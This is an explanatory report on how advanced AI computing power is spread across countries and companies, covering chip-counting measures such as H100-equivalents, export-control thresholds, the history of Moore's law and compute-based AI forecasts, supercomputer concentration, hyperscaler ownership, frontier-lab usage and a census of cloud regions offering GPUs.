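# How evenly advanced AI computing power is spread across the major economies

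## AI chips, and how a country's share of computing power is counted

Computing power for artificial intelligence, or compute, is the processing capacity used to train and run AI systems. Nearly all of it comes from specialised processors designed by a handful of firms and installed by the thousand in large data centres. A country with few of them has to rent capacity abroad or rely on foreign companies' models. Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that keeps public databases on AI chips, data centres and models, reports in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Many forecasts nevertheless treat compute as one worldwide resource that grows at one speed and is available to every large economy. Whether that simplification is fair depends a good deal on what one counts.

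### From design to data centre

An AI chip performs a very large number of multiplications and additions at once, and these make up most of a neural network's computation. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) are the best known. Google designs the TPU, Amazon designs Trainium, and Huawei designs Ascend, the leading Chinese line. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) estimates that the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by the end of 2025, about half of them Nvidia's.

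An AI chip sold as a single unit is an assembly of several parts. The logic dies are the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the most expensive component, hold the model's numbers and feed them to the dies. Advanced packaging joins the dies and memory on a common base, with connections dense enough to keep data moving between them. The big designers use a packaging process called CoWoS. Epoch AI estimates that producing AI chips cost the four designers it tracks about $53 billion in 2025, including dies, memory, packaging and smaller items such as the board and final assembly. That total excludes servers, buildings and power supply.

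A country can have many AI chips without being able to make them. Most chip designers have their chips made by a foundry, almost always TSMC in Taiwan. The foundry prints the dies on machines that only the Dutch firm ASML can supply, then packages them with memory from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron. Server makers mount the chips in servers, which the owner installs in a data centre. Huawei is the exception, since US export controls have shut it out of TSMC and it depends on a separate manufacturing chain.

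Companies use AI chips for training and inference. Training builds a model by running one very large computation on thousands of chips for weeks or months. The chips constantly exchange results, so they need fast links and are usually at one site. Inference runs the finished model for users. Each request uses a small group of chips, and a company can spread requests over many sites.

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates that running China's chatbots, business services, recommendation systems and similar applications would take the equivalent of about 237,000 Nvidia H100s working continuously. Inference chips seldom run at full load, so the author assumed 55% utilization, which raises the installed base to 431,000. Training happens in episodes but works the chips harder. Assuming 80% utilization, the author estimated that it needed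 about 128,000. The author acknowledges that these figures involve a good deal of guesswork. But if inference takes roughly three times as many chips as training, a country's total is a poor guide to the size of model it could train.

### Counting unlike chips

Chips differ so much that adding them up by number misleads. The usual remedy is to convert every chip into H100s, the Nvidia model that was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. The method in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* is to divide a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's and multiply by the number of chips:

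H100-equivalents (H100e) = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ the same figure for the H100)

At 8-bit precision, the H100 can do roughly 2 PFLOP/s (two thousand trillion operations a second). A chip that does 1 PFLOP/s at the same precision counts as 0.5 H100-equivalents (H100e), so ten thousand of them count as 5,000 H100e.

A number written in 8 binary digits, or bits, is less precise than one written in 16, but halving the bit length roughly doubles the number of operations a chip can perform each second. Epoch AI chose 8 bits because it understands that the major laboratories now use that format widely, for training as well as inference.

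US export rules use another measure, total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the operation. For the H100 at 8 bits, this is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. At 16 bits the chip does half as many operations, each twice as long, so its TPP is the same. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) puts the speed of xAI's Colossus, which has 200,000 H100-class chips, at 2 × 10²⁰ 16-bit operations per second. That is 1,000 trillion per chip, which gives a TPP of about 16,000, close to the H100 figure above.

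The table applies both measures to some common chips. The conversions for Amazon and Huawei follow *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025), which assumes an 8-bit speed for the Ascend 910C because Huawei has not published one. The last column is the 8-bit speed times eight.

| Chip | Peak 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | H100e per chip | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPUv7 | about 4,550 | 2.3 | about 36,400 |
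| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 | 1 | about 15,800 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 1,500–1,600 | 0.76–0.81 | 12,000–12,800 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | about 1,300 | 0.66 | about 10,400 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 560–800 | 0.28–0.40 | 4,500–6,400 |

So the 800,000 or so Ascend chips that You and colleagues attribute to Huawei for 2025 shrink to about 530,000 H100e.

For most chips the two measures agree, and dividing TPP by 15,800 gives H100e. They differ for chips with no 8-bit mode. Pilz and colleagues take a chip's speed at the lowest precision it supports and divide it by the H100's 8-bit speed, so a chip that does 1,000 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, and supports no lower precision, has the TPP of an H100 but counts as half of one. This can change national comparisons substantially. In the dataset that Pilz and colleagues assembled, American systems total 850,000 H100e and Chinese systems 110,000,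 a ratio of nearly eight to one. Measured by 16-bit speed, the same systems total 9.1 × 10²⁰ and 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations per second, a ratio of less than five to one. Presumably a larger share of the chips in the Chinese systems run little or no faster at 8 bits than at 16.

Both measures count only the arithmetic speed listed on a chip's data sheet, and Epoch AI calls its own measure an imperfect proxy. The most serious omission is memory bandwidth, the rate at which numbers reach the processor. A language model has to read its stored parameters again and again as it writes, and a fast processor with slow memory spends much of that time waiting. The measures also leave out the links between chips, which matter because a large model runs on many chips at once. They leave out software too. Most AI programs were developed for Nvidia's hardware, and engineers need time to get comparable results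 from other chips. No single number can show, for example, that Trainium2 has two thirds of the H100's speed on paper but a similar amount of memory.

There are signs that measures of computing power are starting to include more than arithmetic speed. In January, the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which writes the export rules, moved some chip sales to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review (BIS, 2026). The change covers chips, such as Nvidia's H200, with a TPP under 21,000 (about 1.3 H100e) and a total memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes a second. In November, according to the summaries in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the institute introduced an index of inference performance that combines arithmetic speed with memory and communication between chips. On that index, the world's capacity for agentic inference, where a model works through a task in many steps, grew 4.6-fold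 in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. If that is right, the countries that receive the newest chips probably have a larger lead in inference than in H100e.

### Location, ownership and use

If an American cloud company builds a data centre in Malaysia and rents it to a Chinese AI firm, the computing power is Malaysian by location, American by ownership and Chinese by use. All three answers are correct, and published figures differ in which one they use.

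Location is the easiest measure to observe. Pilz and colleagues compiled public reports on some 500 AI supercomputers and found about 75% of their performance in the United States and 15% in China as of March 2025, though they estimate that their data covers only 10–20% of the world's capacity. Epoch AI's newer estimate uses a quite different method, based on customs records and domestic production, and gives a similar figure for the United States. Location determines which electricity grid the machines depend on and which government could seize them or switch them off. Pilz and colleagues point out that many of these systems are open to customers elsewhere through the cloud, so location does not determine who gets to use them.

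Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* is the main source on ownership. It counts rented compute under the cloud company, not the laboratory that rents it. OpenAI and Anthropic own hardly any of the chips they use. Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave supply most of OpenAI's, and Amazon and Google supply most of Anthropic's. All these companies are American, so counting by user instead of owner would not change the American total in these cases, but it would change national totals when a company rents chips from a provider in another country. The Chinese figure covers chips that Epoch AI infers vendors sold to companies in China. It omits smuggled chips, which Epoch AI separately estimates could be roughly a third of what China has.

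Of the ways to count a country's share of computing power, the amount it uses comes closest to what most people want to know, but the data on use are the thinnest. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates how much computing power leading developers use, rather than how much they own, but it covers only five developers, all American. Epoch AI also argues that most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to frontier laboratories. ChinaTalk attempted something closer to a national count of use for China, adding chips rented abroad to those inside the country, and arrived at about an eighth of the world's compute. Epoch AI's work on smuggling covers only chips that physically entered China. These estimates measure different things, so they can differ without contradicting each other.

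### Stock and flow

The stock is all the compute accumulated so far, and the flow is what suppliers add in a given quarter or year. The difference matters more for AI chips than for most capital goods because the flow grows so fast. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which means it doubles about every nine months. If the flow grows by a factor *g* each year, compute delivered more than a year ago makes up 1/*g* of all compute delivered to date. With *g* at 2.5 that is 40%, so 60% of the stock is less than a year old and 84% is less than two years old.

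A country's share of the stock therefore follows its share of new supply quite closely. A country that received no new chips for two years would see its share of the world total fall to about a sixth of its earlier level, even if all its old machines kept running. A country's share rises when its share of new supply is larger than its share of the stock. According to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investors' newsletter that relays Epoch AI's figures, the American share was about 72% of all compute supplied from 2022 to mid-2026 but 78% of what suppliers added in the first half of 2026.

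Stock figures also tend to exceed the number of chips in operation. Epoch AI tries to count chips on delivery, but some go to server assemblers first and may not come online for weeks or months. At the present growth rate, a three-month lag would leave about a fifth of the delivered total not yet online. Epoch AI also does not subtract retired chips, though these should matter little because the stock is so new. Most of its 90% confidence intervals span a factor of two, so a difference of a few percentage points between two countries' shares is well within the uncertainty.

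### What an even spread would mean

An even spread of AI computing power could mean that each major economy has an amount in keeping with its size, can obtain the same chips as the others, or could train one of the largest models within its borders. An economy may well meet one of these standards and not another.

Economic size is the simplest factor to test. The parity ratio divides a country's share of world compute by its share of world GDP, so a ratio of 1 means its compute is proportional to its economy. If a country produced a quarter of the world's output and held three quarters of the compute, its ratio would be 3, and the combined ratio for all other countries would be one third. The result depends somewhat on how GDP is measured. Chips trade at world prices, which is a reason to use GDP at market exchange rates. Adjusting for purchasing power enlarges the Chinese and Indian economies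 and so lowers their ratios. A country's share of compute can be based on where chips are located, who owns them or who uses them, and on either the installed stock or the chips added over a period, so readers need to know which measure was used to interpret a ratio.

A country could reach parity with a great many old chips, so a separate test should measure whether its companies can obtain the best chips available to anyone. The January rule for China, for example, caps chips at about 1.3 H100e each, while Google's TPUv7 provides 2.3. Older chips can do the same work at a higher price. Epoch AI finds that computation per dollar doubles about every two and a half years, and that Nvidia's B200 of 2024 does roughly three times as much computation per watt as the A100 of 2020. Developers also eventually stop training frontier models on old chips. Epoch AI estimates that for leading chips since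 Nvidia's V100, the median time from a chip's release to the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years. An economy four years behind could still run a great deal of inference, but it would probably have no part in frontier training.

The remaining test is whether a country could host a frontier training run, one at or near the largest scale yet attempted. Epoch AI gives about 5 × 10²⁶ operations for xAI's Grok 4, the largest run in a list of key findings. That list predates the newest data centres, so current runs may well be larger. At the 40% of peak speed that Pilz and colleagues assume for training, an H100 using 8-bit arithmetic performs about 7 × 10²¹ operations in 100 days. The Grok 4 run would therefore need about 72,000 H100s for 100 days, or twice as many if it used 16-bit arithmetic throughout. At about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, as at Colossus, they would need between 110 and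 220 megawatts on one site.

How strict this test is depends on the threshold chosen. Pilz and colleagues include in their dataset any system on a single campus with at least 1% of the performance of the leading one. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia would easily qualify, with an estimated 7% of the capacity of the leader, SpaceX's Colossus 2. To some extent, a longer run can also make up for having fewer chips. Half the chips could finish the Grok 4 run in 200 days, though the model would be released several months later. Companies may in future spread one run over several campuses, which would help countries that have many medium-sized sites but no very large one. A country can also pass the test by providing land and electricity to a foreign company, which would then own the model trained there.

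## The view that there is one worldwide frontier

AI forecasters seldom apply any of these tests, because the quantities they project are not broken down by country. They usually extend one curve, of chip density or computation per dollar, to estimate the year in which machines will be powerful enough for some task. The curve describes the best hardware on sale anywhere. People often make the further assumption, without noticing, that every large economy has this hardware.

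### Moore's two papers

The best-known curve began as a calculation about manufacturing costs. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, asked how many components, such as transistors and resistors, a manufacturer should put on one piece of silicon. Doubling the number on a simple circuit nearly halves the cost of each, since the silicon and package cost about the same either way. But larger circuits are more likely to have faults and be thrown away, so the cost per component is lowest at an intermediate number, about 50 in 1965. Moore expected this number to double every year, reaching about 1,000 by 1970, at a tenth of the 1965 cost per component, and 65,000 by 1975. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he based this projection on only five data points from 1959 to 1964.

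Moore projected the number of components on the most economical chip. His paper does not address how many such chips the world would make or who would have them, and it mentions no country. He did expect cheaper circuits to make electronics "more generally available throughout all of society". He also pointed out that a manufacturer could spread the engineering cost of a large circuit over identical copies, which gives chipmakers a good reason to sell one design to as many customers as possible. This point is about as close as the paper comes to an argument for a worldwide frontier.

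Ten years later, Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, broke the growth down by source. The number of components on the most complex chips had risen about 65,000-fold since 1959. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32, or 640 together. Moore credited the remaining factor of about 100 to what he called circuit and device cleverness, mostly ways of using less of the chip's surface for wiring and isolation and more for components. He thought cleverness could yield at most another factor of four, so he expected doubling to slow to every two years by the end of the decade.

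Moore's law now usually means this doubling every two years, or growth of about 1.41-fold a year. Moore again named no country. Mollick (2006) finds it curious that people came to call the law the only stable ruler companies can rely on, since Moore himself changed the rate after ten years.

### A timetable shared by five regions

The industry later kept to the trend partly by planning for it. According to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Issue of ITRS*, the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade body, started a national roadmap committee in 1992. Organisations and companies from Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan joined in 1997, and the next year the enlarged committee published the first International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors. The members tried to agree on the technologies the industry would need up to 15 years ahead. Shared dates helped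 them all, because a new generation of chips requires new machines, materials and designs from many firms at about the same time.

The roadmap projected technical requirements, such as transistor dimensions, year by year. Different regions helped write it, but it had a single timetable for all of them. It is the closest thing to an institution behind the idea of one frontier, and it coincided with rapid progress. The National Research Council's *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination* (2009) describes faster technological change across the industry in the late 1990s, with the price performance of microprocessors improving more than that of any other class of chip. The roadmap may not have caused this acceleration, since competition between chipmakers might have produced it anyway.

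The club was never worldwide either. Semiconductor Digest's *WSC opens membership to Taiwan and China* (1998) reported that the World Semiconductor Council, a body of national industry associations, had offered associate membership to the Taiwanese and Chinese associations if both countries committed to abolishing chip tariffs. At the same meeting, the American association announced that it would open the roadmap to foreign participants. Taiwan became a sponsor. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors Examines Next 15 Years of Chip Innovation* (2016), which announced the final edition, does not list mainland China among the five sponsoring regions. Countries without advanced chipmakers could at most buy the products of the shared frontier.

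The association said it ended the series because research needs had changed. By then only a few companies still made the most advanced chips, so a plan for the whole industry had fewer users. The engineers' association IEEE has published a successor. Its *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS™) 2020 Edition* (2020) widened the subject to data centres, communications and quantum computing.

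### From cheaper computation to dates for AI

Forecasters of machine intelligence also assumed a steady trend, but in a different quantity. In *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (1998), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, plotted the computing speed that $1,000 would buy over the twentieth century. He estimated the brain's capacity at 100 million MIPS (million instructions per second) and concluded that cheap machines would reach it in the 2020s. His projection does not mention individual countries, but he noted that cheaper computation does not always give people access to more of it. Between 1960 and 1990 computers became far cheaper, but AI researchers used the savings to buy more and smaller machines, so the power available to any one AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS.

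The inventor Ray Kurzweil drew a similar curve in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), showing calculations per second per $1,000 from the mechanical calculators of around 1900 onward. He stressed how smoothly it ran through two world wars and the Great Depression. His claim is about the best price in the world, and it may well be true even if most countries have hardly any machines. On unequal access, Kurzweil argued that each new technology works badly at first and is affordable only to the rich, but later becomes good and almost free. That argument applies to a fixed capability, and the newest machines remain expensive however cheap the old ones become.

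Later forecasters added budgets. In a 2020 draft report on biological anchors, Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system, using comparisons such as the computation a human brain performs while growing up. She then asked when a developer could afford it:

compute of the largest training run = dollars spent on the run × operations per dollar

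Better algorithms reduce the computing power required over time. Cotra assumed that someone would spend $1 billion on a single training run by 2025 and that this sum would double every two years, up to a ceiling of 1% of American GDP. She used American GDP only to estimate the largest budget anyone is likely to have, so her forecast dates would be the same if Japan or India could afford a tenth of that sum.

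Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) models a single world economy with one worldwide stock of hardware and one largest training run. In the model, as AI takes over more tasks, including research on chips and software, that research speeds up and the next system arrives sooner. Davidson's central estimate was that it would take about three years to go from AI that could do 20% of the economy's cognitive work to AI that could do all of it.

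Apart from Kurzweil in his remarks, nobody in this line of work argues that large economies have similar access to compute, but the units they choose imply it. Writers who plot computation per $1,000 assume that the same money buys the same computation everywhere, and those who estimate a worldwide stock of chips assume that it does not matter where the chips are. These assumptions are reasonable for the questions they asked, but become a problem when someone uses their curves to conclude that Europe, say, will have enough computing power in a given year.

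### Reasons to treat the frontier as one

Falling prices are nevertheless one argument for assuming a single worldwide frontier. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Computation per dollar improves only about 1.3-fold a year, so most of the fall must come from other sources: smaller models, better software, and probably lower profit margins. A customer in Brazil who pays a provider by the word gets most of the benefit without owning a chip, as long as the provider does business there.

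Chip designs also sell worldwide. Each additional buyer helps Nvidia, like Moore's manufacturer, recover the cost of developing a chip. The same TSMC production lines make the chips that go to Texas and to Tokyo. Export controls keep some buyers out, chiefly in China, but most large economies are limited by what they are willing to spend and how much supply they can secure.

AI methods and models spread between economies even more easily than chips. Researchers publish their methods and change employers, and several companies release trained models that anyone can download. An economy that could never have paid to train such a model can still run it. The way scientists work gives this view some support. Bianchini, Geuna and Shermatov (2025), in *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing*, searched the acknowledgments of more than five million AI publications and found that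 in 2024 only about 1% credited a supercomputer. In checks at two universities, the search caught 62–70% of actual supercomputer use, and it left out commercial cloud services. Even so, most published AI research evidently runs on modest machines.

The best reason for a forecaster to ignore countries is that the first appearance of a capability depends on a single training run. Suppose a capability requires an amount of compute *R*, and let *C₁* to *Cₙ* be the largest runs that developers in each of *n* countries can manage. Then:

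date of first arrival = the earliest date at which the largest of *C₁*, …, *Cₙ* reaches *R*

On this view, only the leading country's computing power affects when a model of the necessary size is first trained. The date would be the same whether five countries could train such a model or only one.

### When, who, and how soon others follow

This argument addresses when a capability will first exist somewhere, and even for that question it relies on compute being concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six. If the world's AI chips were divided among ten equal economies that could not pool them, and the largest training run were ten times smaller as a result, the largest run would reach any given size about 17 months later at that growth rate. Forecasts like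 Cotra's spread their probability over several decades, so a 17-month error is small and the simplification is still reasonable.

The formula above gives the date when *R* is reached but not the country that reaches it, so two forecasters could agree on the year and disagree about whether the developer will be American or Chinese. Anyone concerned with military power, regulation or the location of profits also needs to know the country.

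Computing prices alone are a poor guide to how soon other countries can match the leader's training runs. If a country's developers could spend a tenth of what the leader spends and relied only on falling computation prices, which halve about every two and a half years, they would wait more than eight years to afford the run that the leader has just finished. If better training methods also halved the compute required each year, the wait would shrink to about two years and four months. The wait therefore depends mostly on how quickly methods improve and whether they spread across borders, which computation per dollar does not measure. By then, at fivefold growth a year, the leader's newest run would be more than 40 times as large as the one the follower had just matched.

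The largest AI data centres are growing faster than the world's total AI computing power. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity in a single AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year, while the computing power of AI chips sold has grown about 2.5-fold a year. A forecaster who follows only the largest training run is therefore tracking a part of the world's compute that is growing faster than the rest.

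### How much of the growth is Moore's law

Growth of 2.5-fold a year is itself much faster than Moore's law. Over five years it would multiply the compute sold annually by about 98, whereas a quantity that doubles every two years grows less than sixfold. Moore counted components on a chip, so the two are not strictly comparable. The relevant trend for a buyer is computation per dollar, and with it one can take the growth apart much as Moore did in 1975:

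growth in compute sold = growth in compute per dollar × growth in dollars spent

If compute per dollar doubles every two and a half years, it grows 1.32-fold a year. Dividing the 2.5-fold annual growth in total computing power by 1.32 gives 1.9, so customers have nearly doubled their spending on AI chips each year. On a logarithmic scale, this spending accounts for about 70% of the growth. Compute per dollar would have to double every 18 months for cheaper chips to account for half.

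Data on individual machines show a similar pattern. Epoch AI reported in 2025 that the performance of leading AI supercomputers had doubled every nine months and their cost every 13 months. Performance therefore grew 2.5-fold a year and cost 1.9-fold, so performance per dollar grew 1.33-fold a year. These rates come from the dataset of Pilz and colleagues, while the figure of 2.5-fold growth in chip sales is based largely on company accounts.

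Only the gain in compute per dollar is available to every buyer. The table shows how customers whose budgets grow at different rates would fare over five years if total sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year and everyone paid the same prices.

| Yearly growth of the buyer's budget | Compute bought in the fifth year, relative to the start | Share of world sales, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 times | 4% |
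| 10% | 6.4 times | 7% |
| 41% (doubling every two years) | 23 times | 23% |
| 89% | 98 times | unchanged |

A government that spent the same amount on chips every year would end up with four times the computing power, which would look like healthy progress at home, but its share of world sales would fall by 96%. The assumption of one worldwide frontier is most misleading here, because it makes an advantage in spending look like a general advance in technology.

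Spending and better chips contribute more equally to the growth in computing capacity if capacity is measured by work done instead of 8-bit arithmetic. On Epoch AI's index of agentic inference, the world's capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year. If spending roughly doubled over that year, capacity per dollar must have grown about 2.3-fold, so better chips would account for slightly more than half of the growth. But only buyers of the newest chips get those gains in capacity per dollar.

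Rising spending is one source of growth in computing power, and it can run short. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projects that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle will overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. These companies can borrow or sell shares to cover the difference, at least for a while, but most other buyers have less room to do so. If spending stopped rising, the amount of computing power sold would grow at the 1.3-fold rate at which chips improve.

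Growth in computing power has already slowed once. Epoch AI estimates that it was roughly sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. If compute per dollar improved at today's rate, spending grew about 4.5-fold that year. Hints of a further slowdown since 2024 are not statistically significant and may only reflect a pause between chip generations. Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of its July quarter.

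### Supercomputers since 1993

Judging by supercomputers, the older machines most like AI data centres, computing power was already concentrated in a few countries before the AI boom, so the idea of a single worldwide frontier was probably inaccurate even then. The Top500, a list published since 1993, ranks the world's 500 fastest known systems and gives the country of each. Bianchini and colleagues added up the peak speeds by country and found that the top 5% of countries held 58% of the listed capacity in 1993 and 65% in 2023. The top four countries held 74% in 2023.

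Over the same thirty years, computation became cheaper by many orders of magnitude, and for most of that time the industry had a shared roadmap. The number of countries with a machine on the list rose sharply until the mid-2010s, then levelled off at 56. Cheaper hardware made it less expensive to get onto the list, but it did not reduce the share held by the top countries.

The percentages make the comparison over time look more precise than it is. Five percent of 56 countries is about three, and the earlier figure covers fewer countries if it refers only to those then on the list. A count of countries also ignores their size. The United States and China produce more than 40% of the world's output, so a handful of economies would hold a large share of computing capacity even if it were proportional to GDP. The list is incomplete because submission is voluntary, cloud companies mostly do not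 submit their machines, and Chinese centres have largely stopped doing so. Most of the listed systems are used for science and engineering and were not meant for training AI models.

Bianchini and colleagues also measured inequality with the mean log deviation:

MLD = (1/*N*) × Σ ln(*μ* ÷ *yᵢ*)

Here *N* is the number of countries, *yᵢ* the capacity of country *i* and *μ* the average. The measure is 0 if all countries have the same capacity, and it rises as some fall below the average. It is most sensitive to countries with little capacity, but it cannot include those with none because the logarithm becomes infinite, so it probably understates how unevenly capacity is spread across the world. The paper concludes that access to supercomputing has become more unequal and that emerging economies account for very little of the capacity.

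AI machines have been even more concentrated, at least among those Pilz and colleagues could find. At the start of 2019, the United States had about 70% of the performance in their dataset and China about 20%, so the two countries together held about nine tenths, as they did in March 2025. China's share in the dataset reached about 40% by early 2022, though Pilz and colleagues are unsure whether the rise was real or a result of patchy data.

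## The view that companies matter more than countries

The Top500 lists each supercomputer under the country where it is located. For a developer who needs computing power, it may matter more which company owns the machine and whether that company will rent it out. On this view, the useful comparison is between companies, such as Google and Microsoft or OpenAI and Anthropic. The view also implies that a country can do without its own data centres, as a town can do without its own power station, as long as someone will supply it with computing power.

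Training is the easiest computing work to send abroad because no user is waiting for each step, whereas people talking to a voice assistant notice a delay if the server is far away. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024), in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, used interviews with ten experts from cloud companies, policy and research to explain why developers outside the United States could usually send training jobs to American data centres without much loss of performance. A start-up in Chile can therefore use the same chips as one in California if it can pay for them. The World Bank calls compute highly tradable across borders and puts the American share of the world's cloud computing exports at 87%. Even Chinese companies, which cannot buy the best chips, rent some capacity abroad.

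Companies can also transfer computing power to each other much faster than a country can build it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed this spring to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre that its competitor xAI had been using for its own models, along with part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. The contract gave Anthropic use of the chips without moving them from Memphis. Colossus 1 alone has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100 chips, more than half the computing power of all the Ascend chips attributed to Huawei for 2025.

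Computing power is also spread very unevenly among companies. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google held the equivalent of about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world total. All Chinese companies together held just over 5%, less than any one of the leading American cloud companies.

### Assigning chips to owners

Few companies disclose how many AI chips they own, so Epoch AI estimates total sales and divides them among buyers. It assigns Google's TPUs to Google, Amazon's Trainium chips to Amazon, and Huawei's Ascend chips to Chinese customers as a group. Nvidia's chips, which account for most of the world's AI compute, are harder to divide because Nvidia has many customers and seldom names them.

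Nvidia tells investors how much of its data-centre revenue comes from its largest customers, generally about half. Financial analysts estimate that Microsoft accounted for about 19% of Nvidia's total revenue in 2024. Data centres brought in 88% of that revenue, so Microsoft's share of data-centre sales was between 21% and 22% (19 ÷ 0.88). Epoch AI then compares such estimates with each buyer's capital spending. It raised Meta's share from 11% to about 13% for 2025, because an unchanged share would have meant that chips took up a falling part of Meta's budget during an AI building boom. It distributes the chips in proportion to these shares, with a small adjustment because the largest buyers pay less per chip.

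Every step involves some judgement, so Epoch AI runs the calculation many times with different plausible inputs. It reports the median and the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile. Epoch AI points out that two companies' ranges can overlap even when their order is fairly certain, because an error in Nvidia's total sales would move both estimates in the same direction.

Epoch AI estimates that the five largest hyperscalers, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese owners held about 5%, and everyone else, including xAI, smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, and research institutions, held the remaining 24% or so. The hyperscalers probably gained share both by buying more from Nvidia and by making more of their own chips. Google's TPUs, for example, provide almost 4 million of its 5 million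 H100 equivalents. The hyperscalers' share may not keep rising, since Nvidia reported that other customers led its growth in the quarter that ended in January 2026.

Governments appear in these figures mostly as sponsors. Nvidia uses the term "sovereign AI" for projects that governments outside the United States support to further their national interests. These projects made up around 15% of its AI sales in 2025, and Epoch AI believes that companies own most of the resulting hardware. Epoch AI assigns ownership informally, ignoring some joint ventures and outside investors, and does not record where the chips are.

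### Owners and users

Companies rank differently by the chips they use than by the chips they own. Google owned nearly three times as much compute at the end of 2025 as OpenAI rented, yet its laboratory, Google DeepMind, may have had less than OpenAI. Google rents much of its capacity to customers, including Anthropic, and uses some of the rest for search and advertising.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing power available to five leading American laboratories in December 2025. The last column of the table divides each estimate by 16 million H100e, Epoch AI's rough figure for the compute operating worldwide at the time.

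| Laboratory | Compute used (H100e) | 90% range | Share of operating compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |
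| All five | 6.13 million | | 38% |

The 16 million figure assumes that chips begin operating three months after they are sold. If they took six months, only about 12 million H100e would have been in operation, and the five laboratories would have used just over half of that capacity.

The OpenAI figure is the best supported. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI converted this to chips using the mix of Nvidia models on sale as OpenAI expanded. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported $16.3 billion cloud bill gives 1.64 million H100e, which is close to that estimate. The main evidence for Anthropic is a memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. That is about three quarters of OpenAI's capacity, while Anthropic's reported spending on cloud compute was only 42% of OpenAI's.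 Cheaper chips and growth late in the year might explain the gap, but the Anthropic estimate is clearly less reliable.

Epoch AI finds that in 2025 OpenAI split its compute about evenly between serving users and research, including training, so its research used only about 5% of the compute operating worldwide. In 2024, most of its research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. A company can therefore lead in AI with a small share of the world's chips, which is a good argument for watching the accounts of a few laboratories instead of national totals.

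The share these laboratories use is probably rising. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of operating compute at the end of 2025. In its deliberately naive illustration, if they started at 20% and their compute grew a third faster than the world's total, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five.

A shortage of spare capacity would be a problem for the idea that anyone can rent compute from anywhere. Cloud companies have already committed much of their capacity under long contracts, and the hourly price of a GPU had risen about 30% this year by May. A buyer in a country without data centres depends on what the largest customers leave over. But the buyer's difficulty could come from its small budget rather than its location, since a small American company would face the same price.

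### A census of cloud regions

Lehdonvirta and colleagues studied where the chips that anyone can rent are located. Cloud companies group their data centres into regions, each a cluster of linked sites near a particular city, and customers choose a region when renting. In October 2023 the researchers listed every region of Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent, and recorded which Nvidia chips each region offered. They found 187 regions in 39 countries, of which 101 regions in 30 countries had GPUs for rent.

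The researchers then sorted countries by the best chip available. They called the top group the Compute North. It had 17 countries, including the United States and China, that offered the A100 of 2020 or the newer H100, chips suitable for training. Another 13 countries, including Brazil, Indonesia and Switzerland, formed the Compute South. They had nothing better than the V100 of 2017, which can run finished models but may be too slow to train large ones. The rest of the world was the Compute Desert, where the six companies had no GPUs for rent. It included all the poorest countries, but also Norway and the United Arab Emirates, which had cloud regions without GPUs. Only nine regions in the world offered the H100, eight in the United States and one in the Netherlands.

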